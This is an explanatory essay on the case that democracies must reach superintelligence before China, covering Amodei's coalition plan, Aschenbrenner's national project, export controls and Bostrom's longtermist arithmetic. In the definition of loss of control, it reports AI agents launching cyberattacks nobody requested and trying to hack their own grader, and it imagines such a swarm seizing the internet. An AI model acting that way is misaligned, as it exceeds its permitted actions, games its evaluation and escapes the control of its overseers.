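# The argument that democracies must reach superintelligence before China to secure a free future

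## Background: superintelligence, the rivalry with China and the long-term future

Supporters of the argument that democracies must reach superintelligence before China expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than people within years. They think the first country to build such systems could gain power over all others, and perhaps settle how the world is governed for a very long time. They conclude that this country should be a democracy, which in practice means the United States together with its allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published one version of the argument in June 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published another that October. Several executives and the US government have also put forward their own versions.

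The weaker, defensive version of the argument is that the world needs a democratic lead to prevent a lasting dictatorship that relies on AI. The stronger, positive version is that a democratic lead would secure a free world indefinitely. The defensive version could be true even if the positive one is false, because preventing one dictatorship does not prevent later ones or keep the winners democratic.

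### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people. A system that could replace any remote worker, from bookkeeper to molecular biologist, would qualify. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of the race, uses a nearly identical definition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and credits it to the AI researcher Shane Legg.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers *powerful AI*, which he defines more strictly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every tool that a person at a computer has, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times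 human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) gives the example of a government with 100 million geniuses, which might assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and so on. Since the number of copies depends on the number of chips, two countries with the same model could have workforces of very different sizes.

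*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI already has this advantage in the narrow field of chess, where no grandmaster can beat the best programs. A superintelligence would have it over the best weapons designers, biologists and diplomats as well.

Many people expect to reach superintelligence through an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For example, one model might do a year's worth of AI research in four months, and the better model it produces might do the next year's worth in one month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that something like this was starting across the industry. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own next generation.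 He does not expect the rest of the world to keep up. In the 2024 essay, he rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform everything within days, because cells grow at their own pace, factories take time to build, and some problems stay unsolved for lack of data.

A country's *lead* is how much earlier it reaches a given AI capability than another country does. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so the American lead in that technology was four years. A *decisive advantage* is superiority large enough to overpower all rivals, including their nuclear forces. A state would meet this demanding standard if it could find and disable every enemy missile and submarine before any of them could fire. Amodei suggested in June 2026 that a country three years behind in AI might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the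 Second World War. Unlike the swordsmen, however, China could respond with nuclear missiles.

*Lock-in* is a situation in which a political order or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change, perhaps permanently. A ruler might achieve it if his soldiers and police were machines that obeyed only him, since no mutiny could remove him. A free constitution that nobody could ever overturn would also be lock-in.

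*Loss of control* is an outcome in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. What Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, from 2026, illustrates this on a small scale. A swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same dispositions could use a persistent network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. If nobody could dislodge it, that would be full loss of control.

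### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies make the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with the Chinese firms it describes, put the gap in May at several months or more. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might widen to as much as nine months. The advanced chips that these models need come from the United States and its partners. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Export controls, or government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, officially keep the best of this hardware out of China. China's leading supplier is Huawei, which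 would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an analysis Anthropic cites. Chinese firms have made up part of the shortfall by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres just outside China, and training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from early December, puts the value of the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in Chinese hands at $10 billion. In November, Washington and the American laboratories acted against all three practices, but it is uncertain whether they will keep doing so. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to Beijing as both still possible, and something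 in between as more likely.

### Why the far future enters the argument

Most people who want the United States to stay ahead of China have reasons such as military security or dislike of one-party rule. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, have a further reason, which explains why the word "permanent" is so important. It comes from a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that is not about China.

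Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started with an estimate of how many people the future could contain. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, the energy of one star might power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run human minds, the supercluster could therefore sustain

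10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

human lives at a time. Counting a life as about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or around 10²⁹ every second. Readers who doubt that a computer could house a person can use Bostrom's cautious figure instead. He allows ten billion flesh-and-blood people per star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

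Bostrom argued that making sure a good future happens at all matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human choices might speed up or delay the settlement of space by years or decades. He therefore saw the great danger as existential risk, the risk of an outcome that would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He estimated that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

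A short calculation shows where a number of that size comes from. Let *p* be the probability of a good future, and *T* its length in years. Suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability by Δ*p*. The delay breaks even when

(*p* + Δ*p*)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, so that *d* = *T*Δ*p* ÷ (*p* + Δ*p*).

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, *d* is at least *T*Δ*p*. For a future of a billion years and a gain of one percentage point, *d* is at least 10 million years.

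Bostrom did not discuss governments in the paper, but his definition of existential risk can cover them. A worldwide tyranny that lasted a century and then fell would be terrible for the people living under it, but on this way of counting it would remove only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. If the tyranny never fell and halved the value of everything afterwards, reducing its chance by one percentage point would be worth about five million years of delay. A longtermist therefore cares far more about whether the country ahead in 2030 can fix the outcome for good than about which country it is.

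None of this is in itself a reason to race. Speed alone counts for almost nothing in Bostrom's calculation, and losing control of superintelligence would be as permanent as any dictatorship. If hurrying to beat China raised the risk of losing control by more than it lowered the risk of permanent tyranny (with each weighted by how bad it would be), then by the same reasoning democracies should slow down. Some people who agree entirely about the stakes disagree about whether to race.

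The reasoning also rests on moral premises that many people reject. It counts the absence of happy people who would otherwise have existed as a loss, and it does not heavily discount the far future. Bostrom argued that both premises can be weakened somewhat without changing the conclusion. The conclusion does change on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. Some of those people will die waiting for technology that could have saved them, so speed has to be balanced against safety. Amodei, who has felt this urgency personally, mentions in his September 2026 essay that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

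The political argument also depends on an empirical premise, at least when its supporters appeal to the far future. The premise is that something done in this decade can fix the political order for millions of years. Bostrom's paper offers no support for this premise, and its own argument does not require it.

According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom used that phrase in his title to mean the loss from expanding into space late, but writers who use it to support longtermism usually mean the loss from a failed or flawed expansion.

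### Being ahead, staying ahead and settling the future

People who say "the democracies must win" may be making any of three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the democracies are ahead, that they will be ahead for a long time, and that they will settle the future permanently.

Being ahead describes a country's position on a given date, and even that is hard to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much, and for how long. A country could have the best model and still trail in factories, energy or the number of engineers, all of which matter in a war.

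The claim that democracies can stay ahead of China is a forecast. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they tightened export controls and stopped distillation. (Here "lock in" means keeping a lead over a rival, which is much weaker than lock-in as defined above.) The argument for a durable lead is that advantages compound. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and models that do AI research themselves speed up the whole cycle. Anthropic still described an ongoing contest for advantage and rejected the picture of a race with a finish line.

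To settle the future permanently, the leader would have to take some action during its lead whose effects outlast that lead, or make sure that the lead never ends. In a 2024 proposal that *The Hopium Wars* quotes at length, Amodei argues that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", and that this could "optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The word "optimistically" is a fair hedge, but the argument still has to explain how a temporary advantage would produce a permanent result.

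The three claims also do not follow from one another. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, but this settled nothing permanently. In principle, a lead of a few months could settle a great deal if it gave the leader a decisive advantage and the leader used it. An AI system that escaped control could permanently determine the future even if no country were ahead.

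### The texts

The main texts appeared between June 2024 and November 2026.

- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, the case for an American national project to build superintelligence.
- **October 2024:** Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of powerful AI that contains the plan for a coalition of democracies.
- **October 2024:** Tegmark, *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to that plan, arguing that both sides would lose such a race to the machines.
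- **2024 and 2025:** opinion pieces by other AI executives, and official statements such as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.
- **January 2026:** Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI, tyranny among them.
- **14 May 2026:** Anthropic, *2028*, two scenarios for the year 2028, one with a commanding democratic lead and one with China close to the frontier or past it.
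- **10 June 2026:** Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which renews the call for a coalition and asks for government power to block dangerous models.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow the improvement of AI. As Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported, it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.
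- **30 November 2026:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation to govern the pace of AI but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay also disclosed, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported, that Anthropic had delayed the training of an upcoming model to improve security.

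## Dario Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that powerful AI could do, such as curing diseases, relieving mental illness and making poor countries rich. The section "Peace and governance", which contains the coalition plan, is gloomier. In it, Amodei called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace, because it can help either side in a conflict. If anything, he feared that it would help autocrats more, because it makes propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

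Amodei noted that twenty years earlier, American policymakers had expected free trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, and it did not. Many people had also expected the internet to undermine dictators, but it may have done the opposite. He argued that anyone who wanted AI to favour democracy would have to fight for that outcome.

Amodei wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to stop autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. A coalition might protect itself by being about as strong as its rivals, but it would have to be much stronger to change how a rival government treats its own citizens. The plan therefore went beyond the defensive version of the argument from the beginning.

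### From supply chain to bargain

Amodei set out the plan in a single paragraph and called it his "current guess". It starts with three measures meant to give the coalition a lead. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips and the machines that make them, train larger models on more chips as fast as it could, and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same chips and machines.

The coalition can lengthen its lead by scaling up its own AI or by slowing its rivals, as when it denies chips to China. The difference matters to anyone who fears losing control of AI, because denying chips doesn't require anyone to hurry. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark objected mainly to the scaling, which he described as "nerd-code" for racing to build AGI. By September 2026, Amodei himself wanted to slow the scaling while continuing to deny China chips.

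Denying China chips and chip-making equipment works only if the whole coalition takes part, because China can replace American equipment if a Dutch or Japanese firm will sell it the equivalent. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked coalition members to share both freely among themselves and jointly withhold them from adversaries. He called the MATCH and OVERWATCH bills, then before Congress, a good first step.

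Once it had a lead, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", the stick in Amodei's plan. He gave no details in 2024, but in the June 2026 essay he listed cyberdefences, drones, AI-driven manufacturing, classified computing power and shared intelligence. He did not specify in either essay whether the coalition would need a decisive advantage or just enough strength that no rival would choose a war.

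The coalition would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Those benefits could be very large. In what Amodei called a dream scenario, developing economies would grow 20% a year, with half of the growth coming from economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He put income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000. If the population stayed constant, ten years of such growth would multiply that by six (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), to more than $12,000, close to China's level when he wrote.

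The coalition can use AI's benefits to win support only if it is prepared to withhold them, so a poor country whose government declined to support it would presumably get less. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's section on poverty, where Amodei wrote that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else.

As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated. Amodei hoped they would eventually be better off giving up the competition, since they would then receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior enemy. It is uncertain whether China's leaders would ever see it that way.

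### Atoms for Peace

Amodei wrote that the offer would be "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The United States then provided many countries with research reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise not to use them for weapons. Eisenhower's proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957.

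Under both Eisenhower's plan and Amodei's, a country that is ahead in a dangerous technology would share the civilian uses and try to keep the military ones to itself. But Eisenhower made sharing conditional on how a country used its reactor, and he wanted the Soviet Union to take part, whereas Amodei makes it conditional on a country's politics.

Atoms for Peace also shows that sharing can shorten a lead. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Civilian and military uses are probably even harder to separate in AI, because a model that can design drugs and run factories can also help to design and build drones. The risk depends on what members receive. If they receive chips, as Amodei proposed in June 2026, they can keep them after leaving the coalition. The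 coalition could cut off members that only rent the use of models running in American data centres, but many governments would dislike depending on Washington in this way.

### The name and RAND

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". *Entente* is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Tegmark writes in *The Hopium Wars* that the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute that advises the US government, also used the name, and that other people privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark wanted a détente instead, in which the United States and China would each adopt safety standards that allow AI tools people can control, and would keep AGI off the market until somebody could show that it was controllable too.

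RAND does not seem to have published anything under the name "entente", but some of its later papers recommend parts of the plan. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, urged Washington and Seoul to work more closely on the AI supply chain, to restrict or close off China's access to advanced inputs, and to keep Chinese AI firms out of both markets. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) lists allies who share American values and control key parts of the supply chain among the main American advantages.

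Other RAND researchers have taken different approaches. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, asked how the United States could avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than how it could win the race. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is training for a sprint to AGI when the real contest is a marathon to put AI to use. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, called for a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six possible strategies and complained that few people were working on a comprehensive one. So even if the name came from RAND, the entente strategy is not RAND's position.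 Amodei did, however, thank Jason Matheny of RAND, among others, for comments on the June 2026 essay.

### What would make 1991 eternal

Shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government, an idea he called the end of history. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which Fukuyama would turn out to be right about liberal democracy.

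The advantage democracies held in 1991 did not last, as Amodei acknowledges. One reason is that China became rich and powerful by trading with them. Amodei's offer has an explicit political condition and a threat behind it, so the comparison does not refute him. But it does show that a rival can accept the benefits and continue to compete.

Amodei presented this hope as a possibility, not a prediction of permanent victory. He wrote that the democracies "may be able to parlay" a lead that might be temporary into a durable advantage. This would be very difficult, he said, and would take close cooperation between companies and governments and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to use the carrot and when the stick.

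Amodei did not specify in October 2024 how the coalition would turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. One possibility is the bargain itself. If every serious rival gives up competing before the lead runs out, a short lead might be enough, because nobody is left to catch up. But a government that signed because the coalition was stronger has less reason to keep its word once that is no longer true. The coalition would have to stay ahead to enforce the agreement, or find a way to inspect the others that doesn't depend on being stronger.

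The other possibility comes from the second half of "Peace and governance", which critics of the plan seldom quote. There Amodei turned from conflict between countries to the struggle between democracy and autocracy within each country. He suggested that if democracies control the most powerful AI, the technology may help democracy everywhere after all. The coalition could counter autocrats' propaganda and offer people information and AI services that their governments cannot block. He also thought that better health, education and mental health would weaken support for authoritarian leaders.

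His most vivid example is Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and has written about how to do the same elsewhere. Amodei says repressive governments survive by denying people common knowledge. Each citizen may despise the ruler, but nobody dares to act first without knowing that others feel the same way. He suggests that a superhuman AI version of Popović on everyone's phone could help people overcome this obstacle.

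This is the essay's best route from a temporary lead to a lasting result. If the autocracies became stable democracies, no autocracy would be left to end the eternal 1991 from outside, though democracies could still decay from within. But Amodei expected the change to be gradual, and called it "a long and protracted fight". He also made it conditional on autocracies having no technical means to block or monitor the services, which they might well gain once they had comparable AI. A lead of two or three years would end long before such a process finished.

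Both routes therefore need the lead itself to last, or at least to last much longer than the word "temporary" suggests.

### DeepSeek and the two worlds of 2025

In January 2025, Amodei proposed a way to extend the lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released its R1 model, and its models had come close to American performance at a lower cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and people asked whether export controls still made sense. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that they mattered more than ever.

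Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year as developers found more efficient methods. He judged DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, to be worse than the leading American models by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in training cost. V3 would therefore have been exactly on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as American models from the year before (4 × 2 = 8), and he thought the real saving was probably smaller. He also argued that companies would not buy fewer chips as training became cheaper, because better models are worth so much that companies spend the savings on building them. He therefore expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

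That left two possible worlds, depending on whether China could also get millions of chips. If it could, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI on both sides. Amodei did not expect this to be stable. He thought that even at parity in AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead in everything. This step is important to his case because someone who thought parity was safe could support the defensive version without wanting a democratic lead.

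Amodei wrote that if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be unipolar, "at least temporarily". He thought it "unclear whether the unipolar world will last", but saw a possibility that it would, because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones. The United States and its allies might then gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead".

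The argument needs this feedback because an advantage in chips would not be enough by itself. By Amodei's own figure, training costs fall fourfold a year. If Chinese developers had a tenth of the chips and efficient methods spread to both sides, they could match any given American model about 20 months after it appeared, which is how long costs would take to fall tenfold. With a hundredth of the chips, they would need about 40 months. They would need less time if their own supply of chips grew. On these assumptions, China stays behind, but its lag does not keep growing unless the gap in chips keeps widening or American research speeds up in a way that China cannot copy. AI that improves AI might provide that speedup.

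In a footnote, Amodei also changed the terms of the bargain. He wrote that everyone, including China and other authoritarian countries, should have the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that the aim was only to prevent military dominance. This is more generous than the 2024 plan, which required adversaries to give up competing in order to receive all the benefits. It also weakens the plan, because a government that can expect the benefits anyway has less reason to make concessions for them.

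So far, events have not matched either world well. Chinese companies are some months behind in late 2026, even though export controls officially keep the best chips from them. Amodei had also argued that smuggling could never supply enough chips, since $1 billion of trade is easy to hide but $100 billion, "or even $10B", is hard to hide. By December 2026, one commentary put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

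### From eternal freedom to permanent tyranny

A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei used the same feedback mechanism to answer people who expect defences to keep up with AI weapons, with drones fighting drones and better cybersecurity stopping better hackers. He argued that such defences require comparably powerful AI, so their success depends on the balance of power in AI itself. That balance could be lost, because the feedback might give the leader a "runaway advantage" that would be difficult to overcome.

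Amodei had presented this in 2025 as a hopeful possibility for the United States and its allies, but in 2026 he called it a risk and concluded that an authoritarian country must not get there first. He also thought it was much closer. In the DeepSeek essay he had written that AI would "eventually" help to build smarter AI. He now wrote that the process had already started at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code, and that one generation of models might be building the next by itself within a year or two.

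The mechanism is the same whoever is ahead, so it supports hope for democracies as much as fear of dictatorships. Amodei mainly changed which of the two he stressed. In October 2024 he suggested that democracies might keep the upper hand forever, while in January 2026 he warned of uses of AI that would permanently take away people's freedom and put them under a totalitarian state they could not escape. He also claimed less for the democratic coalition than before, saying that if it achieved predominance in AI, it could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

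Amodei wrote in a footnote that withholding chips from China would give the democracies an advantage for only a few years, because after that China would make its own. He wanted to spend part of that time building AI more carefully. The unipolar world would therefore end when China's new chip factories opened, unless AI that improves itself had already given the democracies a runaway advantage.

Amodei still came close to the older hope in one passage. He wrote that somebody could take the stronger position that the AI age might leave democracy as the only viable form of government, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. The comparison is not very convincing. Feudalism gave way because other societies were richer and stronger, whereas he ruled out autocracy because life under it would be unbearable. Unbearable governments can survive, and elsewhere in the essay he explained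 that AI would help them do so, because a dictator whose orders machines carry out no longer needs obedient people. To contain such governments from outside, he also proposed an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and suggested that some of them should count as crimes against humanity.

The June 2026 version of the plan is the most detailed and the least triumphant. Amodei now described a coalition of sovereign states that would coordinate safety rules, help its members through job losses and require them all to reject AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met its standards, and he still hoped that the whole world eventually would. In the 2024 version, even the last adversaries would eventually accept the bargain. Now he allowed that some might never join, and the coalition would then "contain and outcompete" them. Containment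 was American policy towards the Soviet Union for most of the Cold War, when nobody could be sure that it would end as it did in 1991.

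## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a national superintelligence project

Four months before Amodei published his plan, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more drastic one. He had worked on the OpenAI team for controlling superintelligent AI, and has said publicly that the company dismissed him in spring 2024 (Dubach, 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund with the same thesis (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*).

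Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence, gain overwhelming military power from it and then offer China terms, whereas Amodei asked companies and governments to cooperate. In his last chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner admitted that he had almost certainly got important parts of this scenario wrong, but he considered it the most likely course for the decade.

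### From automated research to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner thought AI would need to take over only one job, AI research, to set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers at AI companies read papers, think of ideas, test them by running code and interpret the results. They do all of this on computers, so automating their work doesn't require better robots. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimated that the chips available around 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company when he wrote.

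Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms were making a given amount of computing power about 3.2 times as productive each year (half an order of magnitude), which would compound to 100,000 times over ten years. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, AI would improve within a year by about as much as it had between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), which he compared to a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

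He was therefore assuming that roughly a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. He was cautious mainly because researchers need chips to run experiments, and hiring more researchers does not produce more chips. He thought automated researchers could get ten times as much out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, testing ideas on small models and predicting results better. His friend James Bradbury had asked him why, if extra researchers help so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Academics may contribute little because they have few chips, but that would suggest that chips limit progress more than talent does.

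Economists also object that ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner replied with a rough calculation in which algorithms had become 100 times as efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If a 100-fold gain in efficiency lets a company run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next 100-fold gain takes only ten times as much effort, each round of progress will be faster than the last. However, he attributed all the progress to research effort, although the companies also had far more chips for experiments by the end of those four years.

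He allowed that full automation might take longer. On his slower schedule, AI would make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, at least three times as fast a year later, and ten times as fast by 2028 or 2029. The acceleration Amodei reported in September 2026 fits the first step, but the tenfold step, on which the military argument depends, is still a forecast.

### The Gulf War comparison

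Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to solve robotics, run factories and design weapons, fitting a century of technological progress into less than a decade. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what such progress could do on a battlefield.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, although attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000. He attributed the victory to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, and put the coalition's technological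 lead at 20 to 30 years.

He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq of 20 to 30 ordinary years. A one-year lead would match it only if progress were two or three times faster than that.

Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of months could be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion. The leader might have substantially superhuman AI while its rival's AI was still at roughly the human level. The leader could then hack and shut down the rival's armed forces before building any new tanks or aircraft.

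The Gulf War is better evidence for the longer lead than for the shorter one. The coalition had already built its superior weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a country that is months ahead in AI might have little more than designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether superintelligence could defeat them, as Aschenbrenner expected.

### The Project

Aschenbrenner did not believe that any government would leave a weapon like superintelligence to private companies. In *The Project*, he compared letting a San Francisco start-up develop it to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He presented government control chiefly as a prediction, by analogy with the start of the Covid pandemic, when American officials ignored the danger until March 2020 and then shut down the country within weeks. He expected AI to frighten Washington similarly around 2026 or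 2027, perhaps after a model hacked a critical system or somebody discovered Chinese spies in the laboratories. He predicted that a government project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner imagined the project as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the firms that own the data centres, much like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing. It would not have to look like nationalisation. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

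*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the government could use the Defense Production Act to pressure companies into such a merger. The act allows the president to compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. By taking the best chips for its own project, the government might in effect ban everyone else from training the most advanced models.

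Aschenbrenner thought security alone justified the Project. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that China could steal the weights of an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion and start one of its own, which would wipe out any American lead. He worried even more about the methods used to build models, because these were already worth stealing in 2024 and a spy could pass on many of them in a short conversation. He estimated that they would help China as much as a tenfold increase in its computing power. A security expert had told him that China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority, despite an all-out effort by the companies to protect them. He thought only the government could vet staff thoroughly enough, guard data centres like military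 bases and threaten leakers with prison.

He also wanted elected leaders to control superintelligence. A company's chief executive who had it might be able to overthrow the government, and Aschenbrenner saw no reason to expect the board to stop this. The courts, Congress and the habits of the officer corps had restrained the American armed forces for more than two centuries. Finally, a single project could use part of its lead to make AI safer without worrying that an American competitor would overtake it.

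### Why the winner should be a democracy

Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and he trusts experimentation, competition and the correction of errors. A society whose people can criticise and replace their rulers has some chance of discovering that it was wrong. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot police could permanently end that process, even if he meant well.

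This is a better reason than patriotism, because it could persuade somebody who dislikes the United States. But it counts equally against Americans who would use superintelligence to make their own values permanent. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this danger, writing that it would be hard for anyone to resist the "terrible temptation" to crush dissent and impose a grand plan for humanity. He hoped the winners would let very different values flourish, as the framers of the US Constitution had intended.

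The chapter on the Project relies partly on hope but also proposes some checks. Congress would have a role, the Senate might confirm key officials, and allied governments would share some of the control. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a poor model for this, since even the vice-president did not know about it. But Aschenbrenner did not work out how these checks would operate, and he complained that hardly anyone else had tried.

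### The deal with China

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to end the race without war by offering China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that they would lose decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on technology with military uses. He thought they would agree because they would know they could not win.

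Aschenbrenner wanted two groups of partners. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help develop superintelligence under an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. That precedent may not reassure allies, because in 1946 Congress, which had not known of the agreement, passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. A much wider group, including dictatorships, would receive only the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence to attack them.

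Aschenbrenner considered a treaty before victory "fanciful." He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each would still have thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, however, if a few months of secret work could bring total superiority, the temptation to cheat would be overwhelming. After an American victory, the United States could enforce an agreement, so it would no longer depend on trust between equals.

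China would then have to trust a country that could overpower it at any time. This can go wrong, as it did in Iraq, where the coalition's enormous military superiority did not produce an agreement that either side trusted. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power in 1991 on condition that he gave up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under international inspection. Years of disputes about whether he had complied ended in the invasion of 2003, after which American inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons.

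Even if China accepted the deal and everyone kept to it, the Communist Party would still govern China. This is the clearest difference from Amodei's 2024 plan, which aimed to spread democracy. A promise of noninterference would presumably rule out helping people in repressive countries organise against their rulers. In this respect Aschenbrenner's offer is closer to Atoms for Peace.

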